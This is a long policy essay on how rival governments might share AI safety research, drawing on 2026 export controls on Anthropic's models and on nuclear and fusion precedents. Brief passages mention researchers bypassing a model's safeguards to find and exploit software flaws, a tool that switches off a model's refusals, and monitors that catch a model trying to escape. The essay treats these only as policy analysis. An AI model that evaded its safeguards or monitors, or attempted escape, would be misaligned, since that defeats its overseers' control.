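While 4E091 was still in the regulations but unenforced, Commerce tried a much broader control. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defending software. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single firm without public consultation. Commerce had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

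This letter covered any export of either model, including access by a foreign person, wherever that person was. It applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees but not to US citizens or permanent residents. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login.

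The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software flaws, and in one case write code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. If the finding is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company, at least for the reported technique. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments, which would review an ordinary licence application, had not reviewed the letter.

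Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither ground fits the order well. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, yet the order applied to Canadians and Britons too. The letter also did not name any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although export law defines technology in those terms.

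The larger problem was calling access an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised companies that the remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS didn't have it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar view from the regulations, because someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Commerce could answer that access makes distillation possible, but the essay points out that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, which the deemed-export rule doesn't cover. This is a strong argument that the existing rule doesn't cover model access, though it doesn't settle whether Congress should write a new one.

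Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The partners included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

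The order therefore no longer applies to Fable 5. The status of Mythos 5 is slightly less clear. Anthropic considers it free of the controls, but S&P Global wrote in July that BIS had only "partially reversed" the restriction, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. BIS has not given up the legal theory either. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of models. A safety institute abroad that relies on an American model has to plan for the possibility of losing access overnight.

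### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union and Britain take most of their export control lists from Wassenaar. The EU's 2025 revision added quantum computers and some chip-making equipment but no entry for model weights. Neither has a general deemed-export rule like the American one, though Britain vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects before they can start work.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 applies when controlled items cross the border and also when Chinese citizens or organisations provide them to foreign ones, so it has something close to a rule on deemed exports. A separate Chinese catalogue restricts the export of certain technologies. It has included methods for recommending content to individual users since 2020, which gave the Chinese government a say in any sale of TikTok. A joint project may therefore need approval from both governments, under lists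 they wrote independently.

### A joint interpretability study

Suppose teams at an American and a Chinese university want to find out how a closed American model recognises a safety test. The model's developer gives both teams remote access to the numbers that pass between the model's layers, but not to its weights. The teams plan to publish a paper and their analysis code.

The paper is the easiest part of the project to share. The American export control list has no entry for interpretability, and the researchers intend to publish, so the Americans can send drafts to their Chinese colleagues. The company may review the drafts to remove trade secrets it supplied. If it can also block findings that embarrass it, the work no longer counts as fundamental research, and the Americans have to check the list and the recipient before sending anything unpublished.

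The regulations don't cover the code either if the teams post all of it. But if one program can find and switch off the part of the model that refuses dangerous requests, and the Americans decide to keep it private, the regulations apply to that program. It would probably be classified as EAR99, so the Americans might not need a licence to send it to the Chinese university, but they would need one if the university is on the Entity List.

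It is uncertain whether remote access is an export, because BIS earlier advised that it is not, but the theory behind the June letter implies that it is. The Harvard Law Review essay's argument also protects this study less well than it protects ordinary users, who see only the model's answers. BIS defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology, and a record of the model's internal activity might reveal something about its design. The plan to publish doesn't help, because the model is an input to the research. Sending the model's weights to China would plainly be an export, but since November the company might not need a licence for it. Remote access could therefore face more legal doubt than handing over the model, even though it is safer.

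### Knowledge that becomes free when someone publishes it

Suppose the Commerce Department's export control list included techniques for getting a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. An American institute might then need a licence to show one of them to a single Chinese laboratory, but could post it publicly online without one. Older official guidance, reproduced in Chan Robles' *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, states that the regulations do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". If a technique would help a lone attacker more than a rival state, the law restricts the wrong kind of sharing, because a lone attacker could get the technique from the public post.

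There are still good reasons for the rule. Requiring a licence to send someone a paper that is already online would achieve nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay connects the exclusion to the First Amendment, which protects free speech, so courts might strike down a general duty to ask permission before publishing. The government can also classify dangerous work. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide for universities and companies, quotes the long-standing federal policy that classification is the way to control federally funded fundamental research when national security requires it. But most frontier AI research is private, so this policy does not cover it. Companies currently keep training recipes secret mostly because they want to stay ahead of competitors.

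The rule also gives researchers a bad incentive. A team that wants to work with a Chinese laboratory avoids legal trouble by publishing everything, including parts it would rather show only to its partner.

Congress or Commerce could narrow the exclusion for particular files. The regulations already do this for some published encryption software and for online files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm. Open weights resemble those firearm files because using them takes little skill, but entry 4E091 exempted them. Requiring approval before anyone posts a few named kinds of material, such as question sets that teach pathogen design, looks more workable than controlling safety research in general. The rule would still have to survive a free-speech challenge, and it would not stop a laboratory in another country from publishing the same material.

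## What nuclear states share and what they withhold

Governments have used lists to control nuclear exports since the 1970s. They also rely on inspections, sealed equipment and secrecy rules for inspectors. A country can buy a power reactor and have foreigners train its operators, yet find that nobody will sell it the means to enrich uranium.

This division follows from the physics. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, while bomb makers want about 90 per cent, so they need an enrichment plant to raise the share. Bombs can also be made from plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel and has to be separated from it in a reprocessing plant. A state with a reactor but neither kind of plant is still some way from having a weapon.

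### What the IAEA passes on

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Under its Statute, members "should" provide whatever information would be helpful "in the judgement of the member". The Statute uses "shall" only for scientific information that comes out of a project the agency has assisted. Members therefore must share the results of assisted work but can keep the rest to themselves. An international AI institute could adopt the same rule, so that a country that ran experiments on a shared cluster would have to give its partners the findings, but not its own unpublished methods.

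The agency is more careful when it helps with a project. The IAEA's *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) lists four "sensitive technological areas": uranium enrichment, spent fuel reprocessing, heavy water production, and plutonium handling. (Heavy water lets a reactor run on natural uranium, without an enrichment plant.) The agency can still help in these areas, but if its help makes a "substantial contribution" to a project, the state has to accept safeguards, which in nuclear law means accounting and inspection.

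The rules set no threshold for "substantial". Staff must judge each case by the information and equipment that would be transferred and the size of the project, and the agency's Board of Governors settles disagreements. Publicly available information is exempt, and so are conferences, training courses and exchanges of nuclear data, including data on fusion. Fellowships normally need no safeguards either, but staff must refer a case to the board if the visitor would learn enough to make a substantial contribution to a sensitive project at home. This test is better than the American deemed-export rule, which is based on the visitor's citizenship and immigration status.

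The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has refused help even when the stated purpose was safety. In 2006 Iran asked for help with the safety of a heavy-water reactor it was building at Arak. Western governments feared that the reactor would produce plutonium for weapons, and the board left the project out of the programme it approved. Better safety engineering would have made an accident less likely, but it would also have helped Iran finish the reactor. Sharing AI safety methods poses the same problem when those methods also make a model fit for deployment.

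### Inspectors who must not learn too much

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards on all their civil nuclear material. Their agreements follow a 1972 model, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints. The basic method is accountancy. Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they can measure:

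material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory

If the records show 510 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 508, two kilograms are unaccounted for. Small gaps like this are normal because no measurement is exact, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a first bomb. But in a large reprocessing plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1 per cent error amounts to 80 kilograms, so inspectors also use cameras and seals.

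Material accountancy, the IAEA's main technique, would not detect the theft of a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. Inspectors could count advanced chips much as they count fuel rods, since chips are physical objects that few factories can make. They could not count weights or training recipes this way, so an "IAEA for AI" that relied on accountancy could track only the hardware.

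The limits on what inspectors may learn are easier to transfer to AI. The agency must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises, as long as inspectors can return to read them there. It can also object to individual inspectors. Foreign evaluators could read an AI company's training records under similar terms, though they would still remember what they read.

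It emerged in 1991 how much Iraq had hidden while inspectors checked only the material it had declared. The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. According to the NPT Briefing Book, it was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025. More access also gives inspectors more chances to learn secrets, so Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, which means inspection under agreed limits. One permitted reason is "to prevent the dissemination of proliferation sensitive information". The host might cover a machine or switch off a screen, for example. But the limits must still let the agency do what is necessary for "credible assurance" that the site contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

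In the early 1980s, six countries with centrifuge programmes for enriching uranium agreed that inspectors could enter the halls where the machines stood, at short notice and along an agreed route. Inspectors can see whether anyone has rearranged the pipes to make highly enriched uranium, but they do not see inside the centrifuges. This works because the pipework shows a good deal about what the plant is making. A data centre has fewer outward signs of what it is doing, because its racks look the same whether the chips are running a safety test or training a model to attack networks.

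### The suppliers' lists

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. The group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, including China.

The group's guidelines have two parts, according to its own description, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book (2026). Part 1 covers items designed specially for nuclear use, from reactor fuel to whole enrichment plants, and the related technology. These make up the "trigger list", so called because exporting them triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. Part 2 covers dual-use items. Since 1992, a buyer without nuclear weapons has had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities before it can receive anything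 on the trigger list. It also promises not to pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each government makes its own licensing decisions.

Exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology face the strictest conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that suppliers should not authorise these transfers unless the recipient belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies*, 2011).

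These lists have always had gaps. Suppliers created Part 2 because they discovered in the early 1990s that one NPT member had bought unlisted dual-use items and used them to build listed ones. In 2004 the group added a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods that might be intended for a weapons programme. A list of AI training techniques would probably develop gaps faster, since engineers can often get a similar result by another method without building a new factory.

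The controls also cause political resentment. The NPT promises its members the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful purposes. *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes how developing states accuse the suppliers of breaking that promise. China, although a member of the group, proposed UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject, which the Assembly adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with increasing support. The United States has replied that the treaty gives no unconditional right to technology. France argued in 2004 that the right covers only non-sensitive items, and suggested reviewing the guidelines to make sure they were not too strict on those.

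A club of AI suppliers would face the same complaint and have a weaker answer. The NPT at least promised civil technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, whereas no treaty offers countries a share of AI's benefits for forgoing its dangerous uses. France's suggestion would help somewhat, because a club that tightly controlled weights and recipes could share testing standards and research tools more freely.

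### Centrifuges in a sealed box

A gas centrifuge is a tall, thin cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall. One machine enriches very little, so a plant connects thousands of them in cascades. The hardest part is making a rotor that survives for years at such speeds, and suppliers guard this knowledge most closely.

They can still sell the machines through black-box supply, in which the recipient can operate the equipment but cannot open, study or copy it. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands developed one of the leading centrifuges through their joint company, Urenco. When France wanted to replace its old enrichment plant, its national nuclear fuel company, now called Orano, bought half of the business that makes Urenco's machines. That business built and installed the centrifuges at the new French plant. Orano runs the plant and sells the enriched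 uranium, but it doesn't receive the knowledge needed to make a centrifuge, even though it owns half the manufacturer. The machines arrive sealed and are designed to run for many years without maintenance. If one fails, the operator can isolate it and leave it in place, but only the supplier's staff may do work that would expose the inside.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group now recommends this model. Under its guidelines, suppliers should avoid transferring design and manufacturing technology for established enrichment methods, and should supply plants on terms that prevent the buyer from copying them. They should still share what a regulator needs to know and what the operator needs to run the plant safely. They should also try to design the plant so that it can't easily enrich uranium above 20 per cent.

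Black-box supply seems to have worked well in France, but France already had nuclear weapons and good relations with its suppliers. Russia's sale of centrifuge plants to China in the 1990s was a harder test. China later built its own centrifuges, and the public record does not show how much its engineers learned from the Russian machines.

The nearest AI equivalent to supplying enriched uranium without sharing centrifuge technology is structured access, which lets customers use a model without receiving a copy. It is more secure in one respect, because the model never leaves its owner's servers. But customers can use the model's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation, whereas they couldn't learn to build a centrifuge by examining enriched uranium. The owner therefore also needs to limit how much each customer can ask and have some way to detect many accounts working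 together.

### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, obtained centrifuge designs without having to open a sealed centrifuge. In 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later he spent about 16 days at the enrichment site in Almelo, translating German documents on an advanced centrifuge into Dutch. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copies of the designs and a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

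Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. By then Khan had begun selling the technology abroad. His network supplied centrifuges or designs to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and Libya also received plans for a warhead. Black-box supply protects a design from the customer, but the supplier's own engineers, contractors and sometimes translators still need to see it. An AI company that hides its training recipe from a foreign partner is exposed in the same way if it lets hundreds of its own staff read it.

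The designs weren't enough by themselves. Pakistan spent years getting its centrifuges to work, and it needed special steel, magnets and electrical equipment from abroad. Libya bought thousands of parts but had few people who knew how to use them, and it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Someone who stole a training recipe would likewise still need chips and engineers.

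Stolen weights would be more like stolen bomb material, because the thief would largely skip the slow stage in which a proliferator shops for parts and customs officers have a chance to intercept them. American, British, German and Italian authorities used such a chance in October 2003, when they stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

The Khan network's warhead designs were originally on paper, but investigators later found electronic copies on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family who had worked with Khan. The Swiss government destroyed the material it held, but it couldn't know whether other copies existed.

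### Locks for a rival's weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons. The United States developed them after members of Congress toured bases in Europe in 1960 and saw how little prevented allied crews from using American bombs. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO forces.

The American government also wanted the Soviet Union to adopt such locks, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could kill millions of Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding examines this case and later ones in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). The Americans mostly passed on the idea that a code could keep a weapon under central control. Soviet engineers could build their own lock from that idea, without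 American circuit diagrams or American visitors inspecting their warheads. The Americans could describe the idea without showing anyone how to defeat their own locks.

Ding argues that this was possible because the early locks were simple. Later versions were more complicated and built deeper into the warhead's electronics. To help another country fit one, American engineers would have had to explain how the lock interacted with the rest of the weapon, and the other country would have had to reveal part of its own design. Much of the knowledge was also practical, so engineers could pass it on only by working together, which requires the trust that Ding emphasises.

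The United States had little of that trust with China. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the two countries began cooperating on science in the 1970s and soon extended this to nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and security. Their weapons laboratories made contact in the 1990s, and Chinese scientists were interested in the locks, but the United States did not share the technology. The laboratory exchanges collapsed at the end of the decade, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

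Civil cooperation between the United States and China lasted longer. The two governments opened a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026 for an unofficial dialogue.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States feared that terrorists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. David Sanger and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* in 2007 that the United States had spent almost 100 million dollars on fences, detection equipment, training and other help for Pakistan, but had not handed over the locks. American officials worried about breaking the NPT, which forbids helping a state like Pakistan to make nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials feared that an American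 lock might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons. A government would have a similar reason to refuse foreign software for monitoring its AI models, and publishing the source code might only partly reassure it.

Russia in the 1990s was the more successful case. American and Russian weapons scientists had got to know each other as the Cold War ended, and their laboratories later cooperated on the safety and security of warheads. This fits Ding's argument, though relations between the two governments were also unusually good and Russia badly needed money. With only a few cases to compare, it is hard to tell how much the scientists' trust contributed.

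RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapon locks: experts should build relationships before governments need them, and the United States must avoid advancing Chinese capabilities when it helps with safety. The report also suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting may be safer subjects than technical methods.

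The original case supports slightly more than that, because the United States did share a general technical idea. An AI company could likewise tell a rival that a certain kind of monitoring had detected a model trying to escape, without sharing the monitoring software. But a coded lock cannot make a bomb more powerful, while many AI safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, do improve the model. A filter that blocks dangerous requests is a fairly close equivalent to the lock.

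### One model for both uses

Nuclear suppliers can sell a power reactor with some confidence because its fuel won't work in a bomb. But the centrifuges that enrich uranium for the reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, and a plant that has reached 5 per cent enrichment has already done about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Governments therefore treat enrichment as sensitive even when its purpose is civil.

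A frontier model is more like an enrichment plant than a reactor, because the same weights can serve peaceful and hostile uses. It is also harder than a plant to restrict to peaceful use. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and compare the result with an agreed limit. No single number shows how dangerous a model is, and any assessment can change when a user finds a better prompt. Someone who holds the weights can also train away a model's refusals with very little compute, while a state that converts an enrichment plant has to rearrange equipment that inspectors visit. Governments that want an equivalent of selling reactors without enrichment plants will have to sell access to the model's answers and keep the weights.

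## How ITER shares know-how among its members

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States, and they are building it together so that each of them learns how to build the next one. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, may sell a country working centrifuges while withholding the knowledge of how to make them.

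Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold fuel at about 150 million degrees Celsius. According to ITER's *FAQs*, the machine should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. It will not generate electricity, but the members expect to design power plants using what they learn from it.

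### How magnetic fusion became open

In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a classified programme on magnetic confinement, the fusion method ITER uses. One worry was that a working reactor would release large numbers of neutrons, which could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium for bombs. But the early machines performed badly, and nobody was close to a reactor. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov described his country's experiments in a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, and his hosts found that the work resembled their own. The three governments declassified magnetic fusion research in 1958, in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva.

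This openness soon proved useful. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported that a tokamak had reached far higher temperatures than Western machines. Many Western physicists doubted it, so a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow the next year and confirmed the result. Laboratories elsewhere then switched to tokamaks. At their 1985 Geneva summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev called for international work on fusion, which led to ITER. The members signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007, according to ITER's *Status of Organization*.

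Inertial confinement stayed secret for longer. Lasers make a tiny fuel pellet implode so quickly that it fuses before it can fly apart. In one version, the lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, and X-rays from its walls crush the pellet. In a hydrogen bomb, X-rays from a fission explosion also crush the fusion fuel. American scientists published the general idea of laser compression in 1972, but their government kept much of the X-ray method classified until 1993, and some details are still secret.

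Governments separated the two methods by how much a bomb designer could learn from each, because both might lead to a power station and so could not have been separated by purpose.

### What members owe each other

The Agreement and its annex on information and intellectual property appear in full with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The annex distinguishes between background knowledge, which a member or its contractors already had or developed outside the project, and generated knowledge, which they produce while carrying out the Agreement. For example, if a Korean shipbuilder uses an old welding patent to make a part for ITER, the patent is background knowledge, but a new welding method it invents for the job is generated knowledge.

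Whoever invents something keeps ownership of it, but the member responsible has to share it on terms that depend on the use:

| Knowledge | Public fusion research | Commercial fusion | Other uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free, permanent licence for all members | Licence on terms at least as good as outsiders get | Encouraged |
| Background, not confidential | Free, permanent licence if ITER needs the knowledge | Best efforts to supply the part or license the knowledge | Encouraged |
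| Background, confidential | Best efforts to license the knowledge or sell the finished item | Best efforts to supply the part or license the knowledge | Encouraged |

The rules for confidential background knowledge come close to black-box supply, in which the buyer gets a working part without learning how it is made. If the ITER Organization, the international body that runs the project, needs a company's trade secret to operate or repair a part, it gets a free licence for that purpose only. It must keep the secret confidential and pay for any damage caused by misusing it. Other members have no right to the secret, but if they need it for their own public research, the supplier's country can sell them the finished item instead.

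The annex covers only documented know-how, so it does little to spread a welder's sense of how thick steel will bend. That kind of knowledge spreads when people move, and members can send their own staff to work at the ITER Organization. The organization owns whatever those staff invent there, but they take their experience home.

The organisation must also publish its scientific results, after a reasonable delay to allow for patents. Any member except the European host can now leave, but the licences it has received and granted remain valid. This is sensible, since a former member would keep the knowledge it gained anyway. A country outside the project has a weaker position. Britain took part through Euratom, the EU's atomic energy body, and decided in 2023 not to rejoin it after Brexit. ITER has generally stopped hiring British citizens and giving new contracts to British companies.

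Article 20 of the Agreement allows members to use the project's technology only for peaceful purposes and bars them from passing it to outsiders for nuclear weapons or any other non-peaceful use. Members had some reason to include this rule, because ITER's fuel will contain tritium, a form of hydrogen that is also used to make nuclear weapons more powerful. The article provides for consultation but not for IAEA-style inspections, and it does not limit what members do with technology they developed independently.

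Article 20 also states that no member has to transfer anything if doing so would break its own export laws. The United States could therefore promise to share with China and Russia and still refuse them a particular item. This exemption probably made the Agreement easier to sign, but it weakens the promise, since a member can tighten its export laws later.

### From specification to delivery

ITER's vacuum vessel is the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. It is made up of nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres tall and weighing 440 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

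The ITER Organization sets out the specification for a part in an agreement with a member's domestic agency, which manages that member's contributions. The agency then hires companies to make the part, as ITER's *The world's largest Erector set* (2014) explains. Europe took on seven sectors of the vacuum vessel and South Korea two, but in 2016 they agreed that Korea would make two of Europe's.

Manufacturers build each sector from four segments, with more than 1.6 kilometres of welding, and the parts must fit to within a few millimetres. Korea delivered its first sector in 2020 and its fourth in November 2024. Two companies in Italy made the segments for Europe's five sectors, and the last sector reached the site by October 2026, 16 years after the work began. Marc Lachaise, the head of the European agency, said his team had built on lessons from Korea.

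At the site, workers attach two large magnet coils and a heat shield to each sector, then lower the finished module into the reactor pit. A Chinese-led consortium installed the second module in June 2025 (ITER, 2025). The seventh was installed on 25 and 26 November 2026, and the last two should follow by mid-2027, according to Xinhua's Korean-language report of 29 November.

Each group learns something different. The Korean and Italian manufacturers know how to shape and weld steel this accurately, and which attempts failed. The Chinese-led team knows how to move and align the modules. The ITER Organization has the specifications and test records for all nine sectors. An Indian laboratory can obtain licences for the new inventions, but it has never made a sector and would probably need help from people who have.

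### Why members contribute parts and what it costs

Members contribute to ITER mostly in kind, providing parts, buildings or staff instead of money. The six members outside Europe each agreed to cover 9.1 per cent of construction, nine-tenths of it in kind. They wanted their own companies to gain the experience needed to build fusion plants later. If everyone had paid cash, much of the work might have gone to the companies already best at it. The system also avoids arguments about exchange rates, because each part has a fixed value in ITER's own accounting unit.

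Contributions in kind can also make members depend on one another. Russia still has a role in ITER despite EU sanctions, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) calls the EU's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology a dilemma for Brussels.

Dividing the manufacturing among members creates many interfaces, the places where a part from one country has to fit a part from another, and no single manager controls both factories. In 2022 the ITER Organization disclosed that the edges of some Korean sectors did not match the design closely enough for its automatic welding tools. It had also found cracks in the cooling pipes of the heat shields. In 2023 workers had to lift an installed module back out for repairs. A project run by one country could have made the same mistakes, but it might have caught them more easily before the parts left the factory.

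ITER originally planned to produce its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2018. In 2016 its council moved the date to 2025. A new plan in 2024 put the first research phase in 2035 and the start of operation with the full fuel mixture, deuterium and tritium, in 2039. The 2039 date is four years later than in the previous plan, according to *ITER's new project baseline* from the Polish fusion institute IFPiLM. In November 2025 the project was slightly ahead of the new schedule and had spent less than expected, according to ITER (2025).

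The cost is harder to establish because members pay their own factories at their own prices. In 2014 ITER estimated construction at about €13 billion. *Nuclear fusion*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux, 2026), gives a range of €18 billion to €22 billion. Yet EU auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's contribution alone had risen to €25.8 billion (Feore, 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global*). Europe pays less than half of the construction costs, so these figures can't cover the same things.

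It is also hard to tell how much of the delay and expense comes from dividing up the work and how much from building an unprecedented machine. ITER admitted in 2014 that its procurement system was often "unwieldy and complex", but argued that the project would not exist without it. That seems right, since governments were paying partly to gain experience. The delay still matters for anyone who wants to copy ITER, because an AI project that ran several years late would be studying models that everyone else had stopped using. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER as an example of rivals pooling money and expertise, but add that private fusion companies are on track to overtake it.

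### Which AI components could follow ITER's rules

Verification methods, testing protocols and much of interpretability are the closest AI equivalents of magnetic fusion, because most of this work would be little help to an attacker. Question sets about making pathogens, and the elicitation techniques used with them, are more like the X-ray method in inertial fusion. Governments could keep this material secret and still cooperate on the rest, as they did with fusion for decades.

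Alignment methods are harder to classify because they can also make AI systems more capable. Training recipes resemble the manufacturing know-how that ITER's members want to spread, but a government worried about proliferation would want to keep them secret. Trained weights have no good equivalent in fusion. A member that knew everything about ITER would still need billions of euros and many years to build another one, while anyone with access to a set of weights can copy it in hours.

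Suppose the United States and China founded a joint institute to study how to monitor AI agents, and adopted ITER's annex unchanged. An American company lent a frontier model for the experiments, and the institute's staff invented a monitor that detects when a model is trying to escape. The monitor would be generated knowledge, so both countries could use it for free in public research. The model's weights would be confidential background knowledge, so China would have no right to a copy, but the company could offer paid access instead.

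Other parts of the annex would cause trouble. The institute would have a permanent licence to use the weights for its own work, and if it kept a copy on its computers, a member of staff might steal it. An AI version of the annex should leave the weights on the company's servers. The staff might also discover a more efficient way to train models, and both governments would get a free licence to use it in research. ITER can limit its free licences to public fusion research with some confidence, because a fusion reactor is large and easy to recognise. But a government that received a better training method for use in safety experiments could quietly use it to train a model for hacking.

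ITER's members could also share generously because they had no product to sell and expected little immediate military value. When they signed the Agreement, a commercial fusion plant was decades away. AI companies, by contrast, already sell their models, and armed forces already use AI. Fusion has become more commercial since the Agreement. Evroux puts private investment at €8.6 billion in 2025, with 53 per cent of the global total in the United States and 34 per cent in China. ITER has so far responded by sharing more widely. It has released some of its simulation software as open source, and in June 2026 its council noted that it was passing knowledge to private fusion companies, according to ITER (2026).

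ITER's members can share the experiment and still compete to build power plants, which they develop in separate national programmes. In AI, experiment and product are not separate in this way, because the model that safety researchers most need to study is often the one a company is about to sell.

The members of ITER wanted everyone in the project to gain the know-how, but a government that shares AI safety research with a rival wants the rival's models to become safer without becoming more capable. It could borrow the annex's distinction between background and generated knowledge. However, it would have to limit the free licences to results such as monitoring tools and give partners no automatic right to anything that improves training.

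## Verification methods that check claims without revealing secrets

Verification tools fit the limits that an AI version of ITER's annex would need, because a partner who receives one learns how to test a claim, not how to train a model. If a developer declares that it ran no training job above an agreed size, the other side needs to know only whether that is true. This is the main reason Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as nearly the safest area for rivals to collaborate on.

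The design of a checking tool reveals little, but using the tool is riskier because a rival's equipment or staff may have to come close to models and data that the developer wants to keep secret. Arms-control negotiators had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and they usually solved it by limiting what the instrument could detect.

### Instruments that could see only so much

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States did not trust estimates from distant earthquake sensors and wanted to measure Soviet explosions on site. In 1988 the two countries tried out their methods in the Joint Verification Experiment, with one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan. The American method measured the size of an explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb.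 The cable might also have picked up electrical signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the rules agreed in 1990 let the host block those signals. The treaty came into force that December.

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of limited resolution. Cameras could show details down to 30 centimetres and radar down to three metres, so an analyst could tell a tank from a truck but not study the tank's equipment. Members examined the sensors in advance, and every member could get copies of the pictures. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021, after disputes over flight routes and other issues.

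Warheads are harder to inspect because almost any useful measurement reveals too much. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds plutonium, but its full readings would help an expert work out how the weapon is built. An information barrier is a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector that shows only whether the object passed, usually with a green or red light. American scientists demonstrated one to Russian and IAEA experts at Los Alamos in 2000. Among other things, it checked whether an object's plutonium was weapons-grade and exceeded an agreed mass. Britain and Norway later developed another, although Norway has no nuclear weapons.

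No treaty has yet used an information barrier to inspect warheads. The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it to show a pass every time. One solution is to build several identical devices and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

### Audits and the people who might talk

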